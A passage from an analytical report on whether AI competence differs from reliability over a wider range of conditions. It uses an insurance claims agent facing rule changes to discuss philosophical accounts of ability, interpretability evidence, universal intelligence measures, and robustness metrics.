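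The philosophers Harding and Sharadin address this problem in a 2024 account. They think most AI researchers tacitly assume that a model can do a task if it does the task reliably under some background conditions, such as a prompt and settings. They add a condition about trying. On their account, a model can do a task if, under some background conditions, the following conditional holds reliably: if aiming at the task best explains the model's output, then the output succeeds. They use "trying" as shorthand for the first half of this conditional and do not assume that the model has intentions.

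Under their behavioural test for trying, the output should change when someone changes the input in a way that matters to the task, and stay the same when the change doesn't matter. Suppose a user tells a model to answer 57 whatever the question, and then asks for 23 + 34. The answer is correct, but it would still be 57 if the user replaced 23 with 24, so the model was not trying to add. In the insurance example, a new payout cap is a change that matters, and a redesigned claim form is one that doesn't. An agent whose decisions stay the same under a new cap fails the first part of the test, at least when the test is whether it is trying to apply the current rules.

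Harding and Sharadin would measure an ability by discarding the outputs that were not attempts and counting successes among the rest. This could overstate a model's ability. Suppose a model adds correctly in 300 short sums and produces arbitrary numbers in 700 long ones. If the evaluator discards the 700 as non-attempts, the model scores 300 out of 300. Harding and Sharadin sensibly advise caution when a model attempts only a narrow range of questions, but an insurer using a model to settle claims would need more than caution, because each discarded case would leave a customer's claim unsettled.

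### Success without competence

The four accounts differ on some hard cases. Ryle, Sosa and Chomsky did not write their definitions with language models in mind, so several entries below extrapolate from them.

| Does the system have the competence? | Ryle | Sosa | Chomsky and Firestone | Harding and Sharadin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It succeeds once by luck | No | No | No | No |
| It has memorised the exam | It has a habit | For those questions only | No | Only where no new questions arise |
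| It is a complete lookup table | Probably only a habit | Arguably | No | Yes |
| The answer format defeats it | Yes, if it does well elsewhere | It has the skill | Yes | Yes, if another format works |
| It needs a better prompt | Depends on its other performances | It has the skill | Yes, unless the prompt supplies the knowledge | Yes, unless the prompt stops it from trying |

Lucky successes are the easiest to distinguish from competence. Ryle imagines a drunk chess player who happens to make the one move that ruins his opponent's plan. Spectators will call it luck if most of his other moves break the rules and he would be unlikely to repeat the move in the same position. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives* (2026), a study of what reinforcement learning adds to language models, uses a numerical test. It counts a task as feasible for a model only if the chance of a correct solution is above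 zero by a set margin. This test excludes flukes in long proofs, which a random guesser would almost never get right, but it would not exclude them in a multiple-choice test with four options, where a random guesser succeeds a quarter of the time. It is also lenient, because if the margin is 5%, a model that just meets it fails 19 times out of 20.

Memorised test answers are hard to detect because they produce repeatable success. In 2023, Kıcıman and colleagues found that GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard dataset for testing whether a system can tell cause from effect, so a high score on it was weak evidence of causal reasoning. Harding and Sharadin allow that memorisation can amount to an ability in a restricted setting. For example, an appraiser who has memorised the right verdict on every vase in a saleroom can do his job there, but he could not appraise a new vase.

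In 1981, the philosopher Ned Block described a machine that can hold any conversation up to a fixed length by looking up its replies in a memorised list. Its programmers have worked out in advance a sensible reply for every point in every such conversation. Within that limit, nobody could tell it from an intelligent speaker by talking to it. Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because intelligence depends on how a system produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour itself.

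Millière and Rathkopf likewise deny that a giant lookup table of sums would be competent at addition, because they say it could not handle new cases. This reason works against a partial table, but no sum would be new to a complete table. Harding and Sharadin accept that complete memorisation can be enough for competence, and say that someone who had memorised all the vases there are would be able to detect forgeries. Readers who find this absurd need an account like Chomsky's, on which competence depends on what is inside the system.

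Nobody could build such a table for any interesting task. A table for adding any two numbers of up to ten digits would need 10^20 entries, or a hundred million for each weight in a model with a trillion weights. But a system without a complete table has not necessarily learned a rule. In *Representation in large language models*, Yetman (2025) considers a translator that stores English words by their pairs of adjacent letters and has learned that "kitten" is *chaton* in French. Given the new word "kitty", it matches the pairs "ki", "it" and "tt" to "kitten" and correctly answers *chaton*. This is more than exact lookup, and Yetman argues that the stored letter patterns are themselves representations. But "kitchen" shares the pairs "ki", "it" and "en" with "kitten", so if that word were also new, the system would translate it as *chaton* too. The system copes with a new case only if the resemblance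 it relies on is the one that matters. An agent that worked like this might classify the drone in the greenhouse as a case of fallen branches and pay accordingly.

### Competence that fails to show

Millière and Rathkopf complain that AI researchers apply the distinction between competence and performance in only one direction. Researchers readily say that a good score does not prove competence, but they often treat a bad score as proof that a system lacks competence. Millière and Rathkopf describe three ways a competent system could fail.

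A test may demand something besides the competence it is meant to measure. Hu and Frank used two methods to test whether models are sensitive to grammar. In one, they showed a model "Every child has studied" and "Every child have studied" and asked it to answer 1 or 2 for the better sentence. In the other, they checked which sentence the model gave the higher probability. Checking the probabilities often gave better results, so some models tracked the grammar but could not express it in the required format. In *Deflating Deflationism*, Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues (2025) describe a similar problem with counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Language models receive text in chunks, perhaps "str", "aw" and "berry", and have no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with eyesight.

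Computational limits can also hide a competence. Geiping and colleagues built a model that can refine its internal state any number of times before it answers. They had it fill in the blank in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and had to buy larger jars because the ___ were too big. The model favoured "jars" after a few rounds and "glow sticks", the correct answer, after more rounds. Its weights stayed the same throughout. Commercial reasoning models show the same effect when developers let them write longer chains of reasoning before answering.

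Finally, one mechanism inside a model may interfere with another. Nanda and colleagues trained a small network on modular addition, in which sums wrap around like the hours on a clock (five hours after 9 o'clock is 2 o'clock, for example). The network first memorised answers and then formed a general method. For a while, the memorised answers interfered with the general method on new sums, and performance did not fully improve until further training removed them. Someone judging by test scores alone would have concluded that the network acquired the competence later than it did.

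Prompts are harder to classify, because a prompt can remove an obstacle or do part of the work. Harding and Sharadin think that worked examples in a prompt help partly by getting a model to try the intended task rather than another, while a request for step-by-step reasoning makes it more likely to succeed when it tries. Neither has to supply the answer. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) distinguishes what a system stores from the help it receives on a given occasion. It counts a change in the input as assistance if, with the stored state fixed, the change reduces the work needed to reach a target or improves the result for the same amount of work.

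This separation matters for an agent that has to cope with new rules. If a prompt instructs the agent to reason step by step, and the agent then finds and applies the new payout cap, the agent itself has adapted. If the prompt states that the legislature has capped payouts at a certain sum, the prompt's writer has noticed the change, and the test covers only the agent's ability to apply a stated rule. A prompt with the instruction "check whether any rule has changed" falls between these cases, because the agent deserves credit for what it finds but somebody else thought of checking.

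The answer also depends on what counts as part of the agent. Harding and Sharadin count whatever evaluators keep fixed in every test as part of the model, and treat the rest as background conditions. If the insurer always uses the same prompt, the prompt is part of the system it is buying. In *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) follow Harding and Sharadin, and want evaluators to record which system they tested and its operating context, including its settings, tools and computing budget. Without such a record, nobody can tell afterwards whether the model or the set-up caused a failure.

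### Can any failure count against a competence?

If defenders of a model can always blame its failures on the format, the prompt or the computing budget, the claim that it is competent may be impossible to refute.

A dispute about analogies shows how this can happen. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported that language models matched or beat the average person at completing patterns in strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell found that the models did worse when the alphabet was scrambled, and inferred that the models had no general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions in the alphabet, which models do badly without a tool such as a program interpreter. Millière and Rathkopf find this reply plausible.

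They accept such excuses only if the extra demand actually reduces performance and is conceptually independent of the competence in question. The grammar test meets both conditions, since choosing between "1" and "2" has nothing to do with making verbs agree. The analogy test is less clear, because a critic could say that keeping track of positions in an unfamiliar order is part of seeing the pattern. In that case, Webb and colleagues have only explained why the models lack the competence.

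Grzankowski and colleagues treat the question as a search for the best explanation, so a failure should reduce confidence in a capacity unless something else explains the failure equally well. They grant that a sufficiently catastrophic pattern of errors would count strongly against the capacity, but they don't say how bad it would have to be. They also warn against holding models to a standard that people don't meet. Many models can answer an old riddle in which a surgeon turns out to be the injured boy's mother, but some give the same answer when the text says that the mother has just died. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to people who are asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark and say "two", forgetting that it was Noah. The comparison is a fair reply to those who say that models cannot reason at all, but it would not reassure the insurer, whose problem is an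 agent that mistakes a new case for a familiar one.

Most excuses for a failed test can themselves be tested. If the answer format is to blame, the model should do better in a different format, and in the old format it should also fail easy questions that it otherwise answers correctly. Likewise, a lack of computing time doesn't explain the failure if the model does no better with ten times as much. A defender who refuses to name any test of this kind is no longer making a claim about the model. So it is hard to refute competence with one failed test, but a series of well-chosen tests can make competence very unlikely.

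How much the excuses matter also depends on who is assessing the system. An insurer that cannot change a product's prompt or budget has little use for an ability that appears only under other conditions. A regulator who fears that a model could help someone build a weapon has to take such an ability seriously, because a determined user will look for those conditions.

### Looking inside the model

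If competence is something inside a system, it would help to look inside. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish three levels of evidence. Behavioural evidence is what the model outputs. Representational evidence comes from probes, small programs that try to read a property, such as the position of a piece in a game, from the model's internal activity. Mechanistic evidence comes from changing that activity and seeing whether the output changes accordingly. Mechanistic evidence matters because a model may carry information it never uses, and a powerful probe may compute the property itself instead of reading it from the model.

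The best-known experiment uses Othello, a board game in which players flip each other's pieces. Li and colleagues trained a small language model on millions of games, written only as lists of moves, without giving it the rules or a picture of the board. At its best, the model predicted legal moves 99.99% of the time. The researchers then retrained it with a quarter of the possible games removed from the data and tested it on the full range. It still predicted legal moves 99.98% of the time. If a quarter of the test moves came from the missing games, the error rate on those moves was at most 0.08%, far too low for a model that had only memorised games.

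Li and colleagues also found that a probe could read the state of the whole board from the model's internal activity. When they altered this internal board, for example by flipping a piece, the model predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. The probe was complex enough that it might have computed the board itself, but Nanda and colleagues later showed that a much simpler probe works if it labels pieces as "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white. The editing experiment is unusually good evidence of a disposition because the researchers changed the model's representation of its circumstances and observed what it did. However, it is evidence only about legal moves, since the model was not playing to win.

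Yetman cites another experiment, by Patel and Pavlick, in which the right answers changed. They gave a language model sixty examples pairing numerical colour codes with colour names, then asked it to name colours from a different part of the spectrum. The correct name was among its top three answers 34% of the time, against 13% when the pairings were random. The researchers then shifted all the pairings systematically, so that every code had a new name but the relations between colours stayed the same. The model scored 36%. Memorised pairings would have been useless here, so the model must have learned the new scheme from the examples. In a small way, it showed competence in the sense of coping when the right action changes, although the correct name was still outside its top three answers about two-thirds of the time.

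Other results are less encouraging. Vafa and colleagues trained models on Manhattan taxi rides, and these predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours, performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. In the same study, an Othello model trained on random games passed the tests of coherence, but one trained on championship games failed them. Van Duijn and colleagues think coverage explains these results, since random play reaches all kinds of positions while good players and sensible drivers keep to a small part of what is possible. If that is right, an agent trained on ordinary claims, however many, may have the same weakness as the taxi models.

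Nikankin and colleagues found that language models do arithmetic with a collection of narrow tricks, each suited to certain patterns of numbers. Counting this against the models merely because people do arithmetic differently would be what Millière and Rathkopf call mechanistic chauvinism. They think a method should be judged by how general and flexible it is. By that standard, a collection of tricks could amount to competence if it covered enough cases, but there could always be a new case that none of the tricks covers.

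A good internal map does not guarantee good behaviour. Yetman points out that someone who holds a correct map of Toronto the wrong way round will get lost every time. Similarly, an agent might represent the new payout cap accurately and still pay the old amount. A probe that found the cap in the agent's internal activity would show only that the information was there.

Van Duijn and colleagues report that evidence at the representational and mechanistic levels is mostly absent for language-model agents studied in interaction. Gathering such evidence requires access to a model's weights, so most of the research concerns small models and narrow tasks. Some developers examine their own leading models, but outsiders can't easily replicate the results. For now, a company that wants to know whether a claims agent would cope with a new rule will have to judge by the agent's behaviour.

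## Is competence only reliability over a wider range of conditions?

If an insurer has only an agent's behaviour to go by, competence can look like nothing more than extra reliability. The insurer counts how often the agent succeeds on familiar claims and calls that rate its reliability. Then it counts how often the agent succeeds on claims under the new payout cap and treats that rate as a sign of competence. Both are success rates, and only the claims differ. A sceptic could therefore argue:

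1. Reliability is steady success over a set of conditions.
2. Anyone can add a new circumstance to the set by describing it.
3. So competence is reliability over a larger set.

The engineering definition of reliability allows the set of stated conditions to be large. Once the insurer writes the cap into the agent's specification, capped claims are among those conditions, and handling them correctly is reliability in the ordinary sense. The same will be true of claims for drones that fall through greenhouse roofs once someone writes a procedure for them.

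But this argument shows only that each new circumstance could belong to some set of stated conditions, not that one set contains them all. Similarly, every whole number is smaller than some other whole number, but no whole number is the largest. After the insurer adds the drone, something else will be missing. The sceptic therefore needs a set that includes every circumstance from the start.

### Counting every possible environment

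Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, supply such a set. After surveying psychologists' definitions of intelligence, they describe it as "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments" and turn this into a formula. The formula is what the sceptic needs, although Legg and Hutter were not writing about competence in the sense used here.

In their framework, an agent and an environment take turns. The agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, which is a number showing how well things are going. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many of two tossed coins will land heads, and wins a dollar for each correct guess. With fair coins the best guess is always "one", but a player who notices that the coins are biased will change the guess. The agent's score is:

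Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

- π (pi) is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next action in light of everything that has happened so far.
- μ (mu) is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each possible next observation and reward, again in light of everything so far.
- E is the set of all environments whose rule a computer could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
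- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, which lies between 0 and 1.
- K(μ) is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−K(μ)) is the environment's weight, which halves with every extra bit.
- Υ (upsilon) is the weighted total, which Legg and Hutter call the agent's universal intelligence.

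An environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024, so it counts as much as 1,024 environments of 20 bits each. Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because they think intelligent agents should prefer simple explanations, a principle known as Occam's razor. For example, nearly everyone continues the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

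With this set, the sceptic no longer has to add new circumstances one at a time. A stream of claims that follows the old rules for a thousand cases and then switches to a payout cap is a single environment in E. An agent that keeps paying the old amounts loses reward there, so adapting already raises an agent's score under the formula.

Legg and Hutter's measure also ranks agents roughly as a measure of competence should. They compare IBM's chess computer Deep Blue with a very simple learner that keeps a table of which actions have paid off after which observations. The learner takes the action that looks best 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. Deep Blue is superb at chess, but chess is one fairly complex environment with a tiny weight in the score, and Deep Blue can do nothing in any other. The simple learner scores higher because it earns some reward in almost every environment.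 Legg and Hutter add that Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player if the rules of chess changed, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

However, a high score is not a reason to choose an agent for a particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that nobody would want to ride in a car driven by the agent that is best by this kind of standard, because it would start with no knowledge of Earth. Google's driving system would drive much better but do worse at nearly everything else.

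### Which circumstances count, and for how much?

A success rate depends on the conditions over which it is measured. In *Over What Range Should Reliabilists Measure Reliability?* (2023), the philosopher Buijsman shows that these conditions are hard to choose. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. Buijsman considers someone who believes whatever an image-recognition program reports. The program was right more than 90% of the time in testing, which sounds reliable. But most possible inputs are meaningless static, and the program can fail even on realistic pictures. When Alcorn and colleagues tested one model on vehicles in unusual positions, it misclassified 97% of the possible poses, in one case labelling an overturned fire engine as a bobsleigh.

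A program that is useful on ordinary photographs counts as unreliable if the range includes every possible image. Very narrow ranges also cause problems. Buijsman discusses a person who multiplies two numbers by adding them. Among positive whole numbers, this works only for 2 × 2, but the method is perfectly reliable if the range contains only that problem. Someone who chooses the range after seeing the results can therefore make even a bad system look reliable.

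Buijsman thinks that restricting the range to normal circumstances does not solve the problem either. Programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph have been about 99% accurate for white men and as low as 65.3% accurate for the group they did worst on, even though all of these faces are normal. He proposes counting only cases where the input is similar to the actual one and the program's answer is, or should have been, similar too. He also requires that the success not be accidental, which is close to Sosa's condition that it come from skill.

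This works well for photographs but badly when a rule changes. Two claims filed a day apart can be identical except for the date and still require different payouts, because the cap took effect overnight. Grouping claims by similarity would put both in the same range. Buijsman mentions a related case from the pandemic, when programs that forecast demand went wrong because people suddenly bought far more hand gel and face masks. He leaves open which period a reliability figure should cover.

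No agent copes with every change, so a claim of competence must specify a range too. The range problem therefore doesn't by itself separate competence from reliability, but it does show that widening the range is not necessarily an improvement.

Legg and Hutter include every environment and give each a weight, so the weights take the place of a chosen range. They need those weights to answer critics who cite the "no free lunch" theorem, which is roughly that no method beats any other on average if all possible problems count equally. Legg and Hutter reply that they do not count all environments equally. That answers the objection, but it means that anything we can infer about general ability from the score depends on the weights.

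Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show how much depends on the weights given to environments. An environment's complexity depends on the choice of reference computer, which is in effect a programming language. Changing the language alters every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits. Mathematicians can ignore that change for many purposes, but not here, because each bit halves or doubles an environment's weight. A shift of 20 bits can change a weight by a factor of about a million.

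Leike and Hutter work with a version of the formula that discounts later rewards. The highest-scoring agent is a theoretical one called AIXI, which no computer could run exactly. Suppose AIXI's first action is to turn left. Leike and Hutter construct an environment that never gives any reward to an agent that starts by turning left, and always gives the maximum reward to any other agent. If this environment gets 99.9% of the total weight and the rest is divided among all environments as before, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and an agent that starts by turning right scores at least 0.999 whatever it does afterwards. The new weights still satisfy the formal requirements, since every environment has some weight. For any behaviour that a computer could carry out, including doing nothing, some choice of weights gives it a score close to the highest possible.

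Weights can also be built into an agent as its initial beliefs, and bad ones may then last forever. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that starts nearly certain that any departure from a given routine leads to permanent ruin. As long as the routine earns a little reward, the agent never departs from it and so never learns that the belief is false. A claims agent with such a belief about last year's rule would keep applying that rule indefinitely.

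A defender of the formula can fairly say that these weights are contrived. Leike and Hutter call the reference computers behind their most damaging examples unnatural. Legg and Hutter had conceded in 2007 that rankings could change with the reference computer, while expecting little effect for highly intelligent agents and simple computers. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural reference computer. Markus Müller tried to find a fair average over all reference computers and proved that no such average exists. One could instead allow only computers that can imitate a standard one with a short program, but someone would still have to choose the standard.

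Sensible weights may well give sensible rankings, but choosing them takes a judgement about which circumstances matter, and the mathematics does not settle that. Simplicity is a doubtful basis for an insurer's weights, since the chance that a legislature caps payouts has little to do with how short a program could describe the cap. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly welcomes the wide range of environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor.

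### Circumstances that nobody can list

The drone is a different problem, because no tester could have put one in a sample, given it a weight or written down the right response before anyone at the insurer had thought of drones.

Legg and Hutter's set contains the drone because it contains everything a computer could simulate, whether or not anyone has thought of it. The sceptic's proposal therefore survives as a definition, but it is hard to use as a measure. Nobody can calculate the complexity K exactly, and Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes a practical test difficult to build. Legg and Hutter suggest testing agents on a large sample of randomly generated environments. Such a sample would provide some evidence about learning in general, but it would be very unlikely to include an insurance office with a drone in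 the greenhouse.

They defend the gap between definition and test by comparing competence to randomness. A sequence is random if it has no pattern, and no finite list of checks can establish that. If mathematicians defined randomness as passing a particular list of checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Similarly, if insurers defined competence as coping with a particular list of rule changes, someone could build a system that coped with those changes without being competent.

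The defence is sound, but by making it the sceptic gives up part of what makes reliability useful. Engineers can estimate a failure rate because reliability is tied to stated conditions. Suppose an agent gets 99.9% of listed kinds of claim right, and 5% of next year's claims will be of kinds that nobody has listed. Its overall success rate could be anywhere from 94.9%, if it fails all the unlisted ones, to 99.9%, if it gets them all right. Another million tests on listed claims would not narrow that range.

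In 1953 I. J. Good published a method, based on an idea of Alan Turing's, for estimating how often something new will turn up. The chance that the next case is of an unseen kind is roughly the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of cases. If 10,000 past claims include 40 that were the only one of their kind, the chance that the next claim is of a new kind is about 0.4%. The estimate assumes that future claims will arise in the same way as past ones, so it can't account for a change such as a new statute. It also doesn't measure how well the agent will handle new kinds of claims.

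*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* approaches the same problem from the engineering side. It assumes a system that achieved a perfect reliability score on balanced, unbiased data before release. Such a score is unattainable in practice, but assuming it isolates what can still go wrong after release. The main remaining threat is unpredictable change in the environment, since testing before release covers only a small selection of the conditions the system may meet.

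### Two ways to earn the same score

A success rate does not show whether a system succeeded in a new circumstance because its developers prepared it for that circumstance or because it worked out what to do when the circumstance arose.

*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, centres on the distinction between a system's skill at a task and how efficiently it acquires skills. Chollet argues that skill alone is poor evidence of intelligence because developers can reach almost any level of it with enough built-in knowledge or training data. His measure is complicated, but at its core it divides the difficulty of the generalisation a system achieves by the prior knowledge and experience it needed. A system that masters a new rule from two examples therefore scores higher than one that needs two million to reach the same skill.

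Chollet also distinguishes degrees of generalisation:

- Local generalisation is handling new cases of a familiar kind, such as next week's burst pipes.
- Broad generalisation is handling a wide category of related tasks without further human help, including situations that the developers could not have foreseen. His examples include a car that can drive itself anywhere and a robot that can make coffee in a stranger's kitchen.
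- Extreme generalisation is handling entirely new tasks that have only abstract features in common with earlier ones, as people do.

Local generalisation is close to what this report calls reliability, and broad generalisation is closest to competence.

Chollet adds that a situation can be new to the system without being new to its developers. A claims agent may never have handled a capped payout, for example, but the problem isn't new to its vendor if the vendor gave it the instruction "if a statute limits the payout, pay the lower amount". The drone is new to both the agent and the vendor. Chollet thinks situations that are new to both are the better test, and he designed his ARC-AGI puzzles with them in mind.

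The psychologists Giyoo Hatano and Kayoko Inagaki made a similar distinction for people in *Two Courses of Expertise* (1986). They contrast routine experts, who carry out familiar procedures quickly and accurately, with adaptive experts, who also understand why the procedures work and can modify them or invent new ones. For example, a cook who understands what the eggs do in a recipe can find a substitute. The contrast resembles Ryle's distinction between habits and intelligent capacities. The two kinds of expert may perform equally well on familiar problems.

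Block's machine converses by looking up memorised replies. Legg and Hutter respond to this example by saying that they do not care how an agent achieves a high score, even if it uses an absurdly large table. Leike and Hutter prove that when future rewards are discounted, a table can come arbitrarily close to any possible score by storing what a better agent would do for enough of the first steps. Such a table would usually be far too big to build, but it would appear to adapt, since it stores different actions for different histories.

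Legg and Hutter are partly right on this point. The definition of competence used here does not specify where the capacity came from, so an agent with the right response to a payout cap already stored is competent with respect to payout caps.

The source of an agent's past successes still matters for predicting whether it will succeed again. Suppose two agents each face 20 rule changes and handle 17 correctly. The first agent's vendor had prepared it for exactly those 17, while nobody had prepared the second agent for any of the 20. On changes that nobody had planned for, the first agent succeeded zero times out of three and the second 17 times out of 20. An insurer that expects the legislature to change the rules in a way nobody has planned for should choose the second agent.

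The sceptic can correctly reply that 0% and 85% are also success rates, each over a set of conditions. But a list of circumstances alone could not define that set, because the same payout cap belongs to it for one agent and not for the other, depending on what their developers did beforehand.

### Telling situations apart

*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, preprint, October 2026) gives a condition that any competent system must meet. Mahran represents a system by how it groups the situations it may face. Two situations are in the same group if the system cannot tell them apart. The system's response depends only on the group, so it must be the same for every situation in that group.

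If a system does not distinguish two situations, it gives the same response to both. When no single response is right for both, it gets at least one wrong. Competence at a task therefore requires a system to distinguish every pair of situations that need different responses.

The proof shows that practice cannot fix some failures. If a claims agent never sees the date of the loss and has no information about the cap, it cannot distinguish a claim from before the cap from an otherwise identical one from after it, so it can be right about at most one of them. It may still have a good record, because if one claim in sixteen falls under the cap, an agent that always pays the old amount is right 93.75% of the time. Choosing at random between the two amounts would not help, because the agent's probabilities of being right on the two claims still could not add up to more than 1.

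Sometimes the remedy is as simple as adding a tool that checks dates against the statute book. This does not change the language model, but the deployed system can now distinguish the two claims. Mahran notes that the answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system.

However, a system can tell situations apart without being competent. Mahran's example is a system that copies its input back, which gives a different output for every input but is competent at nothing. The proof also assumes that the system carries no memory from one case to the next. For an agent that keeps records, the reasoning still works if those records count as part of the situation.

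The sceptic can accept all of this, since a system that fails on one of two claims is also unreliable over the pair. But the result shows a weakness in the phrase "a wider range", because a range can widen without requiring a system to draw any new distinctions. A good padlock stays shut in frost, heat, rain and dust, but it has no competence because the right action never changes. Adding just one capped claim to a file of a million old ones, however, does require the system to draw a new distinction.

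### What the sceptic can still say

The obvious amendment is to define competence as reliability over a range in which the right action varies and which includes changes nobody prepared the system for. This definition is reasonable, and most attempts to measure competence roughly follow it. But it gives up the original claim, because a wider range is no longer enough, and a company could double the range of conditions in which an agent operates every year without ever testing its competence.

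The sceptic's more practical reply is that the distinction stops mattering once preparation is broad enough. If a system has a good response ready for every change that occurs, its owner has no reason to care whether it could have coped with others. Legg and Hutter say much the same: "what matters is *how well something works*".

For closed tasks, competence is only reliability over a wider range of conditions. A program that has stored the best move for every position in noughts and crosses needs no further competence at the game, because no other positions can arise. The argument also has some force for large language models, which have learned from so much text that many situations new to their users are not new to them. A model trained on text about hundreds of payout caps may need little ingenuity to apply a cap that is new to its user.

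How much the vendor can prepare for depends on how the changes combine. A policy might have 30 rules, each of which may or may not change next year. If each change can be handled separately, the vendor has only 30 things to prepare for. If changes interact in pairs, there are 435 pairs to consider as well. If every combination needs its own preparation, there are 2^30, or just over a billion. Insurance law is probably somewhere between these extremes, since a cap on water damage rarely affects theft claims but may well interact with a new rule on deductibles.

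Even when an agent's preparation was sufficient, its owner usually learns this only afterwards. Someone choosing an agent today needs evidence about how it will handle changes that haven't happened yet, and the most relevant evidence is how it has handled changes it wasn't prepared for. The distinction between competence and reliability is therefore useful to someone deciding whether to rely on a system next year, though it may make no difference when reviewing the system's past performance.

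### When adapting makes a system less reliable

*Perspectives on a Reliability Monitoring Framework for Agentic AI Systems* argues that making a system more adaptable can make it less reliable. That could hardly happen if competence were only reliability over a wider range of conditions. Adaptability is meant to keep an agent reliable as its surroundings change, and it may give agents an advantage over older systems, which need retraining when the right answers change. But according to the chapter, current methods of adapting are not good enough, and adapting poorly can itself cause failure. The argument is conceptual, and the chapter includes no measurements to support it.

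A simple example shows how the loss can arise. Suppose that 100 of every 10,000 claims fall under a changed rule. An agent that never adapts gets those 100 wrong and the rest right. An adaptive agent detects 90% of the changed claims and handles them correctly, but it wrongly treats 2% of ordinary claims as changed. It makes 10 mistakes on changed claims and 198 on ordinary ones, for a total of 208. The adaptive agent copes much better with change but makes more than twice as many mistakes overall. At these rates, it makes fewer mistakes than the other agent only when more than about 2.2% of claims fall under a changed rule.

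Even when trial and error leads to a better method, an agent performs worse while it is learning. Legg and Hutter compare an agent that quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per turn with one that explores for 80 turns, earning an average of 0.2, and then earns 1.0 per turn. After 100 turns the totals are about 90 and 36. The explorer doesn't catch up until turn 640, so which agent is better depends on how long the job lasts before conditions change again.

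Exploration can do permanent harm. Leike and Hutter discuss a theoretical agent that, unlike AIXI, eventually performs about as well as possible on average in every computable environment. To do this, it has to take exploratory actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It may also enter a trap, a part of the environment where little reward is available and from which it cannot escape. It would still meet the standard if it did as well as possible inside the trap.

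Hatano and Inagaki thought that people are more likely to become adaptive experts where conditions vary and they can experiment when little depends on the result. Live insurance claims vary, but too much depends on the result for an agent to experiment with them. An insurer that wants an adaptable agent could let it practise on closed files, where a wrong payout costs nobody anything.

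## Tests that change a familiar task

Closed files are good for testing as well as for practice. The insurer already knows the right payout for each one, so it can change one detail of a settled claim, work out the new payout and see what the agent does. Researchers do the same with exam questions, pictures and office tasks.

The simplest score for such a test is accuracy on changed items divided by accuracy on unchanged ones. Agent A, which gets 99% of familiar claims and 40% of changed ones right, keeps about 40% of its accuracy. Agent B, which gets 96% and 85% right, keeps about 89%. In this case the ratio sensibly ranks B above A.

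But weak systems can score well on this ratio, as Claude 3 Haiku did when Rabanser and colleagues reworded the airline tasks. The same thing happens when the rules change. In *Towards Robust Long-Lived Agents*, Shijue Huang, Hangyu Guo and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models long series of tasks in simulated applications and changed the rules or tools partway through. Gemini 4 Argon, the strongest model, averaged 81.1 points out of 100 overall and 50.4 on the tasks where a change first mattered, a ratio of 0.62. The small model Qwen3.5-9B averaged 0.89 and 0.74 points. Its ratio of 0.83 is much better, although it could do almost none of the tasks. Subtracting the scores instead of dividing them also favors the small model, which lost only 0.15 of a point while Gemini lost 30.7 points.

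### Comparing a system with its peers

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed comparing each model with others of similar ordinary accuracy. They imagine one classifier that falls from 80% to 75% when the pictures change and another that falls from 90% to 76%. The 90% model is still slightly better on the new pictures, but anyone would have expected a bigger lead from its head start. To make that expectation precise, they fit a line through the results of many standard models. A model's *effective robustness* is its distance above the line:

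ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

- acc₁(f) is the accuracy of model f on ordinary items.
- acc₂(f) is its accuracy on changed items.
- β(x) is the fitted baseline, which gives the changed accuracy to expect from a model whose ordinary accuracy is x.

Suppose the insurer has tested a few dozen other claims agents and found that β(x) = 2x − 1.2 fits their results well (this baseline is invented, like the agents).

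| | Familiar claims | Predicted for changed claims | Actual | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 99% | 78% | 40% | −38 points |
| Agent B | 96% | 72% | 85% | +13 points |

The baseline predicts that agent A will do better than agent B on changed claims too. Agent A's shortfall of 38 points suggests that its good record depends on something specific to the old claims. Agent B does 13 points better than agents at its level usually do.

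This baseline can hold only over a short range, because it predicts negative accuracy for any agent that scores below 60%. Taori and colleagues avoid the problem by fitting their lines on a logit scale, which stretches distances near 0% and 100%.

A weak system can still score well on effective robustness. An agent that gets 70% of familiar claims and 40% of changed ones right is 20 points above its predicted 20%, so it scores higher than agent B on this measure, but no insurer should buy it. Taori and colleagues found a real example in models trained to resist deliberate distortions. On a test with video frames, these models were on average 6.7 points above the line. But in one family of models, such training lowered accuracy on the frames by an average of 8.5 points compared with the same models without it. Taori and colleagues therefore also report this before-and-after difference, which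 they call relative robustness. A buyer who isn't training a model can look at accuracy on the changed task alongside effective robustness.

An agent's apparent robustness also depends on which peers the insurer uses to fit its baseline. If those peers cannot look up statutes, any agent that can do so will seem remarkably robust.

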